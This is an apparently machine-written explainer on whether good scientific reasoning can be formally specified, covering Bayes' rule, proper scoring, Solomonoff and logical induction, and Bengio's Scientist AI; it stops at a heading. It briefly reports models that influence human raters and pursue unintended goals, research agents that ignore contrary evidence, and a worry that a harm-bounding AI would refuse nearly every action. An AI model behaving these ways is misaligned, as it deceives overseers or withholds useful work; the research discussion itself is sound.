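# Specifying an AI as a provably good scientist, and the limits of checking it

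## What it means to specify a good scientist

Specifying an AI as a provably good scientist is an approach to AI safety. Its supporters want to write a short, exact statement of what it means to reason well from evidence, build a system that meets it, and then prove or test that it does. They want this partly because nobody can read a modern AI model to find out whether its conclusions deserve belief. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data, and each model consists of billions of numbers, with no list of rules to inspect. People could read and argue over a short statement of what a trustworthy reasoner does, and hold the machine to it. Critics answer that good reasoning has no such short statement, or that no feasible check would show that a system meets one.

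Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering, where people have long had the same argument about much humbler programs.

### A program that sorts

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do, separate from how it does it. Sorting is a common teaching example. *What is a sorting function?* quotes a definition from a well-known algorithms textbook, in which the output must be a reordering of the input with no number larger than the one after it. This specification is complete and shorter than most code that meets it. It is also easy to check on any particular run, by going through the output once to see that nothing is out of order and then confirming that every item appears as often as it did in the input.

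The sentence is a behavioural specification because it describes only the input and the output. Programmers know dozens of ways to sort a list, and the sentence fits all of them.

If the specification required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Someone could prove this mathematically, and the program would still be useless. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means showing that the specification describes what people wanted. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research priorities in AI safety, puts the two as questions: "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" The empty-list program would pass verification, but its specification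 would fail validation.

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on formal verification (using mathematical proof to show that programs meet their specifications), compares writing a specification to wording a wish for a genie. It warns that proving the wrong theorem can leave people worse off, because they now feel safe. The programming-languages researcher Pavel Panchekha describes a University of Washington team that set out to verify the software controlling a neutron therapy machine. One can prove that the beam turns on and off when it should, but nobody knows enough about the world to prove that the machine cures cancer, which is what the patients want from it.

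*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The procedure answers yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with an example of the failure. A sorting program has almost no environment to model, but Seshia et al. note that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. They also think that writing a formal specification for a learned component is hard and perhaps sometimes impossible, so they suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a specification can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object without defining "recognises a pedestrian".

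The equivalent of minimum distance for a scientist would be a precise measure of epistemic competence, which is reliability in forming accurate, suitably uncertain beliefs from evidence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) includes in this competence the ability to judge how reliable a piece of evidence is. This description seems right, but two engineers could build very different machines and each claim to have met it. Probability theory offers a more precise definition.

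### Bayes' rule, calibration and scores

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 80% of the time, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. These starting probabilities, 50% each, are the priors. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the weighted coin with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the evidence E is in:

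P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the overall chance of three heads, which is half of 0.125 plus half of 0.512, or 0.3185. The probability that the coin is weighted is therefore 0.512 × 0.5 / 0.3185, or about 80%. This new probability is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next flip. Each further head multiplies the odds on the weighted coin by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so a tail on the fourth flip would lower the probability from 80% to 62%.

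Bayes' rule determines how evidence should change beliefs, but not which beliefs to start with. Someone who began with only a 10% suspicion that the coin was weighted would be at 31% after the same three heads. More evidence closes the gap, and after forty flips with 32 heads, both people would be above 99%. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* relies on this effect when it argues that a real system can begin from fallible guesses. The exception is a person who gave the weighted coin a probability of exactly zero, who would stay at zero even after a million heads while following the rule perfectly. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that gives every computable hypothesis some prior weight, is the best-known attempt to avoid this problem.

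Obeying the rule thus doesn't guarantee being right, so a specification must also compare predictions with what happens. Calibration is part of that comparison. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, so that it rains on 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. But a forecaster can be calibrated without learning from what she observes. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and weighted coins that land heads 80% of the time. Someone who announces a 65% chance of heads before every flip of every coin is calibrated, since 65% is the average over the bag, but has learned nothing from the flips. A Bayesian who has seen a coin land heads on its first three flips announces 74% for the next one. She is also calibrated, and her forecast uses what the earlier flips revealed about the coin.

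A scoring rule can tell the two apart. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened: zero for a certainty that comes true, and further and further below zero as the stated probability of the actual event shrinks. If the true chance of heads is q and the forecaster states p, her expected score is

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

and a little calculus shows that this is highest when p equals q. After the three heads, with q at 74%, stating 74% earns −0.572 on average, stating 65% earns −0.591, and stating 99% earns −1.200. A rule under which one's true probability always gets the best expected score is a proper scoring rule. It is easy to write an improper one by accident. If the score were simply the probability given to what happened, with no logarithm, the best policy in the same situation would be to announce 100% heads.

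Calibration and the logarithmic score are behavioural, since both can be computed from the stated probabilities and the outcomes without knowing how the forecaster thinks. Researchers already use this framework on scientific material. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) examines what leads an AI system to shift its belief in a scientific claim, and measures this by treating the weighing of evidence as calibrated forecasting. The test draws on real biological data but simplifies the task considerably. The models receive structured summaries instead of papers, and, as with a coin toss, every hypothesis is either true or false and each domain starts at even odds.

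### How good a specification is it?

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, lists five criteria for a useful formal specification. It should be mathematically clean, be easy to reason about, describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside, have broad agreement among designers and users, and change little when the system does. Formal verification has had its successes with compilers and cryptographic libraries, which fit these criteria. Web browsers do not fit them, and according to the essay, it is doubtful that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification of one.

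Bayes' rule plus a proper score only partly succeeds as a specification of "reasons well from evidence". The formulas are mathematically very clean, but they take P(E | H) as given. The coin puzzle supplied those numbers, but a biologist has to estimate the probability of seeing a certain blot on a gel if a certain gene causes a certain disease, and much of scientific skill goes into such estimates. The specification is also only partly easy to reason about. People can prove general facts about Bayesian reasoners, but no person can work out what an ideal one would conclude from ten thousand papers. Sorting is easier to check because anyone can sort a short list by hand and compare the results.

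The boundary is clear for a forecaster, who takes a question and returns a probability. It is less clear for a researcher who also chooses which experiments to run and which questions are worth asking. Stability is the strongest mark. Bayes' rule is the same in geology and genetics, and the next discovery won't change it.

Agreement is harder to judge. Everyone accepts Bayes' rule as a theorem, but far fewer people accept it as an account of science. Galois ran into a similar problem when it spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, the document format. PDF has a maintained standard and many implementations, but PDF readers try to open broken files and each repairs them in its own way. As a result, for most files in a large collection, nobody can say whether the file is good or bad. By the company's own account, its specification neither matches real PDF readers nor captures what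 they should do. Scientific practice has no maintained standard. If the share of disputed cases is as large in science as in PDF, a clean formula will cover the easy cases and miss most scientific work.

### Why competence may be easier to specify than values

Supporters reply that the alternative looks worse in nearly every respect. Much work on AI safety aims to build machines that want what people want. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, from the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, describes human values as difficult to specify, open to revision and far from universally shared. *Complexity of value* states its thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. On this view, the shortest exact description of what people want is very long, and any simple goal proposed as sufficient is almost certainly wrong.

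Competence can be checked against what happens in the world. A forecast of rain turns out right or wrong regardless of what anyone hoped, and people with opposed politics can accept the same score, but no instrument measures whether an outcome was good. *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment, the project of giving an AI the intended goals, has no simple core, and that there is no reliable ground truth about whether an output is aligned.

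The contrast seems real to the extent that questions can be settled. It is weaker for claims that nobody can settle for fifty years, and for judgements such as how much evidence is enough to approve a drug, which depend partly on values because someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. A specification of competence also leaves open how people use the answers, since accurate chemistry can help a poisoner as well as a doctor.

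### Three questions to keep apart

Stating a specification, building a system that meets it, and checking that a given system does are separate problems, and some specifications allow only the first or the first two. All three are possible for sorting. A program that determines, for every other program, whether it eventually stops is easy to specify, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. A system that gives the probability of each volcano erupting in the next thousand years is easy to specify with a proper score and may be possible to build, but we can't finish scoring it for a thousand years.

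For some small parts of good science, the answer to all three questions is already yes. A laboratory that tests enough hypotheses will make some false discoveries by chance, and statistical procedures can limit the expected share of discoveries that are false. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) presents software that prevents an AI system from testing a hypothesis without updating its error budget. The paper also includes an 855-line, computer-checked proof of the theorem behind one such procedure, though the theorem does not cover whether the hypotheses were worth testing.

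Checking science raises a difficulty that checking sorting does not, because a system can produce results without reasoning scientifically. DENDRAL, a program from 1965, worked out molecular structures by generating candidates and eliminating those that didn't match the evidence, and a chemist could inspect every step. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares it with today's research agents, which routinely ignore evidence they have gathered and fail to revise their beliefs when the data contradict them, yet still produce results. A behavioural specification can in principle rule this out, because it covers every possible input and can require the agent to change its stated probability whenever it receives contrary evidence. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) likewise applies its norms to observable behaviour, such as how a system expresses confidence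 and weighs evidence, so it doesn't have to settle whether an AI has beliefs. But a tester sees only some of the inputs, and an agent that does well on those may still reason badly on others.

The idea is a family of proposals with no single founder, and people who support one often reject another. LawZero thinks a good scientist can be specified, as a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. So did *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), from the British research funding agency ARIA, which sought AI that estimates probabilities relative to a world model (a mathematical description of the part of the world that a guarantee is about). *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* leans against a single specification, since it wants agreed thresholds of competence for each domain. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* argues that an ideal reasoner can't be built,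 because it would need unlimited computing power, but an approximation can. *Training AI to do alignment research* proposes checking a system by experiment, withholding all training data from after 2020 and seeing whether the AI forecasts better than people and finds the key results for itself. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives reasons to doubt that such checks can work, because a theory can take decades or centuries to verify and the better theory may predict worse in the meantime. Even supporters of formal proof disagree about using it for AI. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one participant argues that engineers need only verify systems they have designed for verification, while another, himself a proponent of software that carries its own proofs, finds the proposals for AI "wildly unrealistic".

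## The case that good inference has a short definition

Solomonoff induction, devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, supplies the priors that Bayes' rule does not specify. It gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express, and its formula fits on one line. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue between an enthusiast and a sceptic, presents the method as a short program that would "do good epistemology", or reason well about matters of fact, if it ran on an infinitely fast computer.

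The enthusiast argues that a definition of good reasoning can be useful even if following it would take an infinitely fast computer, and gives chess as a precedent. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Poe correctly worked out where the man was hiding, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in algebra follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess player has many moves to choose from. In 1950 Claude Shannon published a procedure that would play perfectly, given enough computing power, by following every possible line of play to its end. It took another 47 years, new ideas and faster machines for a computer to win a match against the world champion, but after Shannon, engineers knew what they were trying to approximate. On this view, someone who thinks good reasoning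 can't be defined is repeating Poe's mistake, because Solomonoff has already given engineers a similar ideal to approximate for reasoning.

### Every program is a hypothesis

If we encode everything a reasoner observes as one long string of ones and zeros, the reasoner's task is to give the probability that the next bit is a 1. A hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and returns such a probability. "This is a fair coin" is a very short program that always returns 50%, while a detailed simulation of the weather would be much longer.

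A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program gets about one part in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one part in a million. The weights must not add up to more than 1, and this takes some care. If "0", "1" and "01" were all valid programs, they alone would have weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The usual remedy is to choose a programming language in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The universal prior is then

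M(x) = the sum, over all programs p, of 2^(−length of p) × p(x)

Here x is a string of bits, and p(x) is the probability that program p gives to the whole string, which comes from multiplying the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn. To predict, the reasoner compares the two ways in which the string could continue:

P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where x1 means the string x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with every program gaining or losing influence according to how well it has predicted so far.

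Even an extreme head start for a short program doesn't last long if the program predicts badly. Suppose a 1-bit program always gives a 99% chance to a 1, and a 200-bit program estimates the frequency of ones from the data. The short program starts out favoured by a factor of 2^199, a number with sixty digits. If about half the bits are ones, each 1 roughly doubles the short program's lead and each 0 divides it by about fifty. The lead therefore shrinks by a factor of about 25 every two bits on average, and is gone within about a hundred bits.

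Measuring simplicity by program length can also settle disputes that an informal appeal to simplicity can't. When the Andromeda galaxy was only a hazy patch in a telescope, some people used Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are better, to argue against the suggestion that it was a vast collection of stars, because so many extra stars seemed excessive. But a program that already generates stars in one place needs few extra lines to generate them elsewhere, and the universal prior gives lower probability to longer programs regardless of how many stars they generate. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, which causes its own difficulties.

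### A limit on total error

The main argument for this prior is a theorem about how wrong it can be. Suppose the data come from some process whose probabilities a program can compute, and that the shortest such program is K bits long. The process may involve real randomness, as a coin does. The program that describes it is one term in the sum, and no term is negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

where μ(x) is the true probability of the string x. Mathematicians call this property dominance. *The New AI* gives it in a general form, with an unspecified constant in place of 2^(−K).

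The bound on error follows in two steps, using the logarithmic score. A forecaster's total score on a string is the logarithm of the probability that she gave to the whole string. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality shows that Solomonoff's reasoner never falls more than K × ln 2 behind someone who knew the true process from the start. The second step uses a standard inequality. If the true chance of a 1 is q and the forecaster states p, she loses at least 2(q − p)² of expected score on that prediction. (In the earlier coin example, stating 65% when the true chance was 74% cost 0.019, and 2 × 0.09² is 0.016.) Adding this up over all predictions gives

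total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.347 × K

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, count the squared error on both possible outcomes, which doubles the figure.

If the shortest program for a process is 1,000 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700. In a sequence of a trillion bits, that is fewer than one in twenty million. But the theorem does not limit when the bad predictions occur, so they could all fall within the period that somebody cares about.

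The guarantee is stronger when the process involves no chance. Whenever the reasoner guesses the next bit wrongly, it has given the right bit a probability of at most one half, and this can happen at most K times. With K = 1,000, it makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses this step in its bounds on errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the probabilities the reasoner places on wrong bits add up to at most K × ln 2 over the whole sequence, or about 693 here. In a noisy process, even someone who knew the true probabilities would keep making mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the number of extra mistakes the reasoner makes grows only like the square root of the number that person makes, so when that person's mistakes have grown a hundredfold,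 the reasoner's extra mistakes have grown only about tenfold.

A version of the argument works even if no program describes the world correctly. Dominance holds for every program in the sum, so the reasoner's total score can trail any computable forecaster's by at most an amount that depends on the length of that forecaster's program.

### Why nobody can run it, and what an approximation keeps

Solomonoff's method is incomputable, meaning that no computer can carry it out, however long it runs. Suppose someone tries to calculate M(x) by running all the programs side by side. After a while, some have returned their probabilities and others are still running. A program that is still running might finish in the next second or never, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which. She can add up the weighted probabilities returned so far, and this total will rise towards M(x), but she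 can't tell how much is still to come. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so a short program that has run for a century without returning a probability could still overturn it.

Readers of Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), which republishes the Arbital dialogue, thought that this weakened the chess analogy. One commenter, gjm, pointed out that Shannon's perfect procedure is a finite calculation, and that Shannon also described a weaker version that real machines could run. A sceptic can say that no possible technology would be enough for Solomonoff induction, which a modern Poe could never say of chess. Restricting the method to programs of at most N bits, run for at most N steps, makes it computable. But it would still take an absurd amount of computation, and there is no bound on how far the result is from the ideal, because a short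 program might be about to produce its output when the step limit stops it.

Another commenter observed that an infinitely fast computer could sort a list by trying every possible order, but that a programmer learns very little from this about how to sort. Someone replied that even this is progress over not understanding what sorting is. That seems right about definitions, but it doesn't help anyone compare a real system's answers with the ideal ones.

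Large language models may offer an approximation that takes less computation. Developers train them to predict text from a wide variety of sources, using the logarithmic score. A model that did this perfectly would behave like a Bayesian mixture of its sources, much as Solomonoff's reasoner is a mixture of all programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of artificial programs with limited length and running time, hoping to approach the universal mixture. Li and Teng build on this work and ask how much of the error bound remains if a model's total expected score falls short of the ideal mixture's by a small amount η, measured in bits.

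In the worst case, for a process whose shortest program has K bits, the bound on total squared error grows from the order of K to the order of K + η × 2^K. When K is 1,000, 2^K has 302 digits, so the bound is useless even if η is tiny. Li and Teng construct predictors that fail this badly, which proves that no better worst-case bound exists. If the ideal mixture gives an opening sequence a probability of one in a million, a predictor could copy the mixture perfectly except that it answers "50%" for each of the 10,000 bits after that opening. This flaw worsens the expected score by at most 0.01 bits because the opening is so rare. But in a world that always starts that way, the predictor always makes 10,000 useless predictions in a row.

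The extra error is much smaller on average, only of the order of η, if worlds occur with the probabilities the prior assigns them. Li and Teng also cover intermediate cases, where some kinds of task are up to C times more common in use than in training. The term that depends on η then grows by a factor of up to C. If a task is a thousand times more common in use than in training, a shortfall that hardly mattered in training could matter a thousand times more. They suggest that this helps explain why models can do well on benchmarks and badly in unusual situations. That is a problem for anyone who wants an AI scientist, because researchers deliberately look for unusual situations.

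### Beliefs as prices

Solomonoff's reasoner runs every hypothesis to the end, so it is never uncertain about what a hypothesis predicts. But physicists can write down an equation and spend years finding out what it predicts. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give the claim a probability of 10%.

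The proposal treats probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps publishing proven theorems, much as a community of mathematicians would.

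Traders bet against these prices. A trader is a program that produces orders to buy and sell each day, depending on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it takes to produce the orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labeling sentences true or false that the proofs published so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such labelings, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

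Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks only 50 cents a day. From then on, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader exploits the market by gaining 50 cents a day forever.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, states it in one sentence after introducing the terms, and adds that the exact meaning of "efficient" is not crucial. The criterion adapts an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that rational beliefs should not let a bookmaker arrange bets that guarantee the bookmaker a profit. But a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can always arrange such bets, so a reasoner would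 have to know all of mathematics to meet this requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

### How to build a market that nobody can exploit

This method is computable, unlike Solomonoff's. The algorithm starts with a single trader. Suppose the trader orders (0.7 − price) shares of some sentence, so that it buys when the price is below 70 cents and sells when it is above. The reasoner can avoid losing money to this trader by setting the price at 70 cents, where the trader orders nothing.

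With many sentences, the argument uses a rule that moves each price by the number of shares the trader would order at the current prices, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money. The orders must change smoothly because of sentences such as "my price is below 50 cents today". A trader that switched abruptly from buying this sentence to selling it at exactly 50 cents could profit at any price.

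The algorithm finds approximately suitable prices by brute-force search. At these prices, the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which adds up to less than a dollar over all time.

The algorithm deals with every efficient trader at once by giving each a budget that caps its losses and merging them into one giant trader, with more added each day. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too. The reasoner sets prices that the giant trader can't exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them either.

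### Many virtues from one requirement

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner in mathematics, and claim that their algorithm has the first 12. They designed it for only two of these: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. The rest follow, usually because a trader could easily profit from a reasoner that lacked the property.

Convergence is the simplest example. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time. Prices must therefore settle. They also cannot settle at zero for a sentence that the proofs will never refute. Otherwise a trader with one dollar could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, and end up with an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth a dollar.

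The reasoner also learns patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input, and the program takes longer to run as the inputs grow. Checking the thousandth output might take a million days. If the reasoner kept setting low prices on the claims that each output is 0, 1 or 2, a trader could repeatedly buy them and profit once they were proved. So after some point the price of the nth claim must be close to $1 by day n, long before the proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. If no efficient method can find a pattern, as is probably the case for very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" goes to 10 cents.

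Calibration follows as well. If the reasoner repeatedly announces probabilities near 80%, and the share of those sentences that are true settles, it settles near 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger result: if the share of true sentences settles within a group that an efficient method can pick out, the reasoner's average error in that group goes to zero. The forecaster who announced 65% for every coin would fail this test, because anyone could pick out the coins that had landed heads three times. These guarantees don't cover claims that come in ever larger clusters, each all true or all false. A reasoner who can't foresee the clusters is right to say 50%, yet its record will look badly calibrated most of the time.

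The criterion even recovers part of Solomonoff's achievement. In the limit of unlimited time, the probability the reasoner assigns to any finite string of bits is at least a fixed positive constant times the probability Solomonoff's prior assigns to it.

Speed is the most obvious omission. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes computing power, can take extremely long to converge, and cannot decide which questions deserve thought. The definition also omits a requirement that sounds essential to science, that confidence in a universal law should approach certainty as the confirmed cases come to cover every case. No computable reasoner whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can meet this requirement for all mathematical statements.

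The criterion also constrains only a reasoner's behavior in the limit. A logical inductor can have nonsensical beliefs on day 23, or on any finite number of days. So no record of past prices, however long, could show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. By contrast, the specification of sorting is useful largely because a single wrong output proves that a program doesn't meet it.

### Theories as traders

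Logical induction deals with mathematics, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in 2026 that it could be developed into a formal account of science. Ngo had previously argued that the Bayesian picture, in which a reasoner gives probabilities to statements that are either true or false, suits only simple, restricted domains. Solomonoff induction assumes that the truth is already among its hypotheses. In most research it isn't, and the hard part is thinking of any theory that explains the data.

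He sees traders as more like scientific theories than Bayesian hypotheses are. At any moment most traders have not yet entered the market, just as nobody has yet thought of most theories. A trader can bet on a few questions and ignore the rest, just as nobody expects the conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything that happens. Several traders can also do well at once in different areas, while Bayesian hypotheses compete for shares of a fixed total of probability.

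Ngo thinks logical induction would need four additions, one of which is a way for old evidence to support new theories. For example, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions, and general relativity later gained credit for explaining this. Solomonoff's reasoner gives old and new evidence equal weight, which is safe because each extra bit added to a theory to make it fit halves its prior. A trader in logical induction earns nothing from events that happened before it started trading. Scientists fall in between, giving some credit for explaining old facts and more for successful predictions, partly because they can't measure how much complexity a theory hides. It is unclear how a market could do the same, because a new trader's bets would have changed past prices, and one might have to rerun the whole history.

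The account would also have to separate models from trading tricks. A trader can profit by noticing that "A or B" is cheaper than A alone, without any view about either. Ngo hopes that, over time, most of the money would go to traders with insight into how the world works, but he has no proof.

Theories also change, and a scientist who corrects one mistaken part of a theory keeps much of the credit it had earned, whereas a new trader starts with no record. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to, or invest in, one another. He is unsure whether these additions matter or only bring back detail that the original formulation was right to leave out.

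Finally, he adds that a theory's wealth can fail to reflect how true it is. If a mostly true theory's money were split among a hundred slightly different versions, each version would be poor but still mostly true. And because the big profits come from betting against the consensus, a contrarian might grow richer than a more accurate trader who agrees with everyone. One reader added that wealth may mean little in the original algorithm, because the proof works however one divides the budgets among traders.

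The proposal is a research programme and so far has no algorithm or theorems. It also gives some reason to doubt that the definition is short, since each of the four additions makes it longer. The definition would still fit on a page if each addition needed only a few lines, but if each needed a list of special cases, it would start to look as if good science has no compact definition.

### A short definition of long reasoning

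Supporters of a short definition can agree that a good experimenter follows no short rule, because Solomonoff's sum already includes any ability that a program could reproduce. The sceptic in Arbital's dialogue suggests that the innate wiring of a human brain would take 75 megabytes to write down. If the experimenter's innate abilities take that much, their advantage over the ideal reasoner is at most 600 million bits of logarithmic score over all time, while the webcam in the dialogue delivers about 4 billion bits of data every second. Everything she has learned since birth reached her as data, which the ideal reasoner could have seen too.

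Logical induction treats her mathematical intuition in much the same way. If her hunches about unproved theorems are reliable, and a program could produce them efficiently, then some trader bets on them and the prices must eventually reflect what she knows. Winning at chess has a short definition, in rules that take up a page or two, even though the books on how to play well fill libraries. To show that good inference has no such definition, a critic would have to find a part of it that no program could reproduce, or one that never affects any prediction.

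## The Scientist AI proposal

No computer can run Solomonoff's method, and a logical inductor would take far too long to be useful. Anyone who wants an AI scientist soon will have to train a neural network and try to make it approximate the ideal answers. The Scientist AI is a detailed plan for doing this from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his organisation LawZero. They want a network whose probabilities approach the posterior of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who has seen a fixed set of data. They also claim that the right kind of training would be very unlikely to produce a network with goals of its own, a safety claim that was never part of Solomonoff induction or logical induction.

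### From a blog post to a theorem

In a 2023 blog post, Bengio compared the AI he had in mind to a physicist who reads all the literature, works out which theories fit it and never does an experiment. A 2024 post added a rule for deciding when an action is safe. The AI would keep track of every theory that the data left plausible, and would reject any action that would cause major harm according to even one of them. It would therefore reject an action that was this harmful according to the true theory, as long as that theory was among the plausible ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which Bengio wrote with several colleagues, formalizes this idea by deriving upper limits on the probability of harm from the most pessimistic of the theories that still fit the data well. The limits depend on the true theory being among the candidates from the start.

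Some readers of the 2024 post worried that such an AI would never do anything, because some plausible theory implies harm from almost any action. One reader replied that an AI too cautious to take charge of a burning aeroplane could still invent useful technology. The same reader thought the greater danger was that programmers might keep reducing the system's caution until it did something useful.

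In February 2025, Bengio and his colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues against the rush to build AI agents that plan and act for themselves and offers the Scientist AI as an alternative. The mathematical case followed in mid-2026 with *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which traces the danger in today's systems to how developers train them. A language model first learns to imitate text by people, who have goals and sometimes deceive one another. Developers then reward it for answers that human raters like, and it can earn that reward by influencing the raters. Bengio and his co-authors call the result implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's answers.

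The Scientist AI proposal relies on the difference between predicting what agents will do and being an agent. A forecaster can predict that a storm warning will empty the beaches without wanting them empty. In a talk on the research programme, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared the system he wants to the laws of physics, which yield predictions but have no preferences about outcomes.

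### A medical claim becomes data

Suppose a drug company announces that its new tablet prevents migraine. A language model trained on the announcement learns to produce similar sentences. In the Scientist AI, a step called contextualization would first rewrite the announcement as a statement everyone can accept, whatever they think of the tablet: "On 3 March 2025, the company stated in a press release that its tablet prevents migraine." Bengio and colleagues call this kind of record a communication act. They use a different syntax for factual observations, which are direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. A blood test reading could be recorded as a fact, but a patient's report that her headaches have improved would be a communication act. When in doubt, the system should choose the communication act.

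Every record must be either true or false, so "Hello!" can't be a record, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" can. Recording moral and political claims in the same way, as things people said, lets the system learn from them without anyone first deciding whether such claims can be true.

The line between verified facts and communication acts isn't always obvious. Bengio and his co-authors give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although people inferred it from centuries of measurements. Elsewhere they say that scientific theories people communicate should count as communication acts. Someone, or some program, has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to record as facts, and that takes some of the scientific judgement the finished system is meant to supply. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it.

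A system given only communication acts might learn only what people say about tablets. The design therefore requires it to explain what people say using latent statements, which are statements about the world whose truth nobody has observed directly. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the candidate explanations must include the statement that X is true. So "the tablet prevents migraine" gets its own probability, as do other possible explanations, such as "the company needs to reassure its investors".

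As an invented example, suppose the tablet starts with a 20% chance of working, and the company would be 90% likely to announce success if it works and 60% likely if it doesn't. After the company announces success, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the tablet works to only 27%. Now a hospital with no stake in the tablet reports that it works, which the hospital would be 70% likely to do if that were true and 10% likely if it weren't. The probability rises to 72%. The hospital's claim counts for more because it depends more on whether the tablet works. In the real system, the network would have to learn how reliable sources are from the dates, names and venues attached to the records, rather than being given these numbers.

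Bengio and colleagues argue that the ordinary meaning of "the tablet prevents migraine" is the simplest one for a network to use, even when no record says directly whether the statement is true. If the tablet works, that fact helps to explain the press release, the hospital's report, their translations into Japanese and the results of later trials, which the network would otherwise have to explain separately. A network that gave the words some other meaning would need extra complexity to fit the same records. They treat this as an assumption, and suggest testing whether the network's probabilities stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a statement, and whether it handles contradictions properly. The argument is more convincing for tablets, where blood tests and death records also constrain the answer, than for subjects where almost all the data are people's opinions.

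### The Predictor and the Explainer

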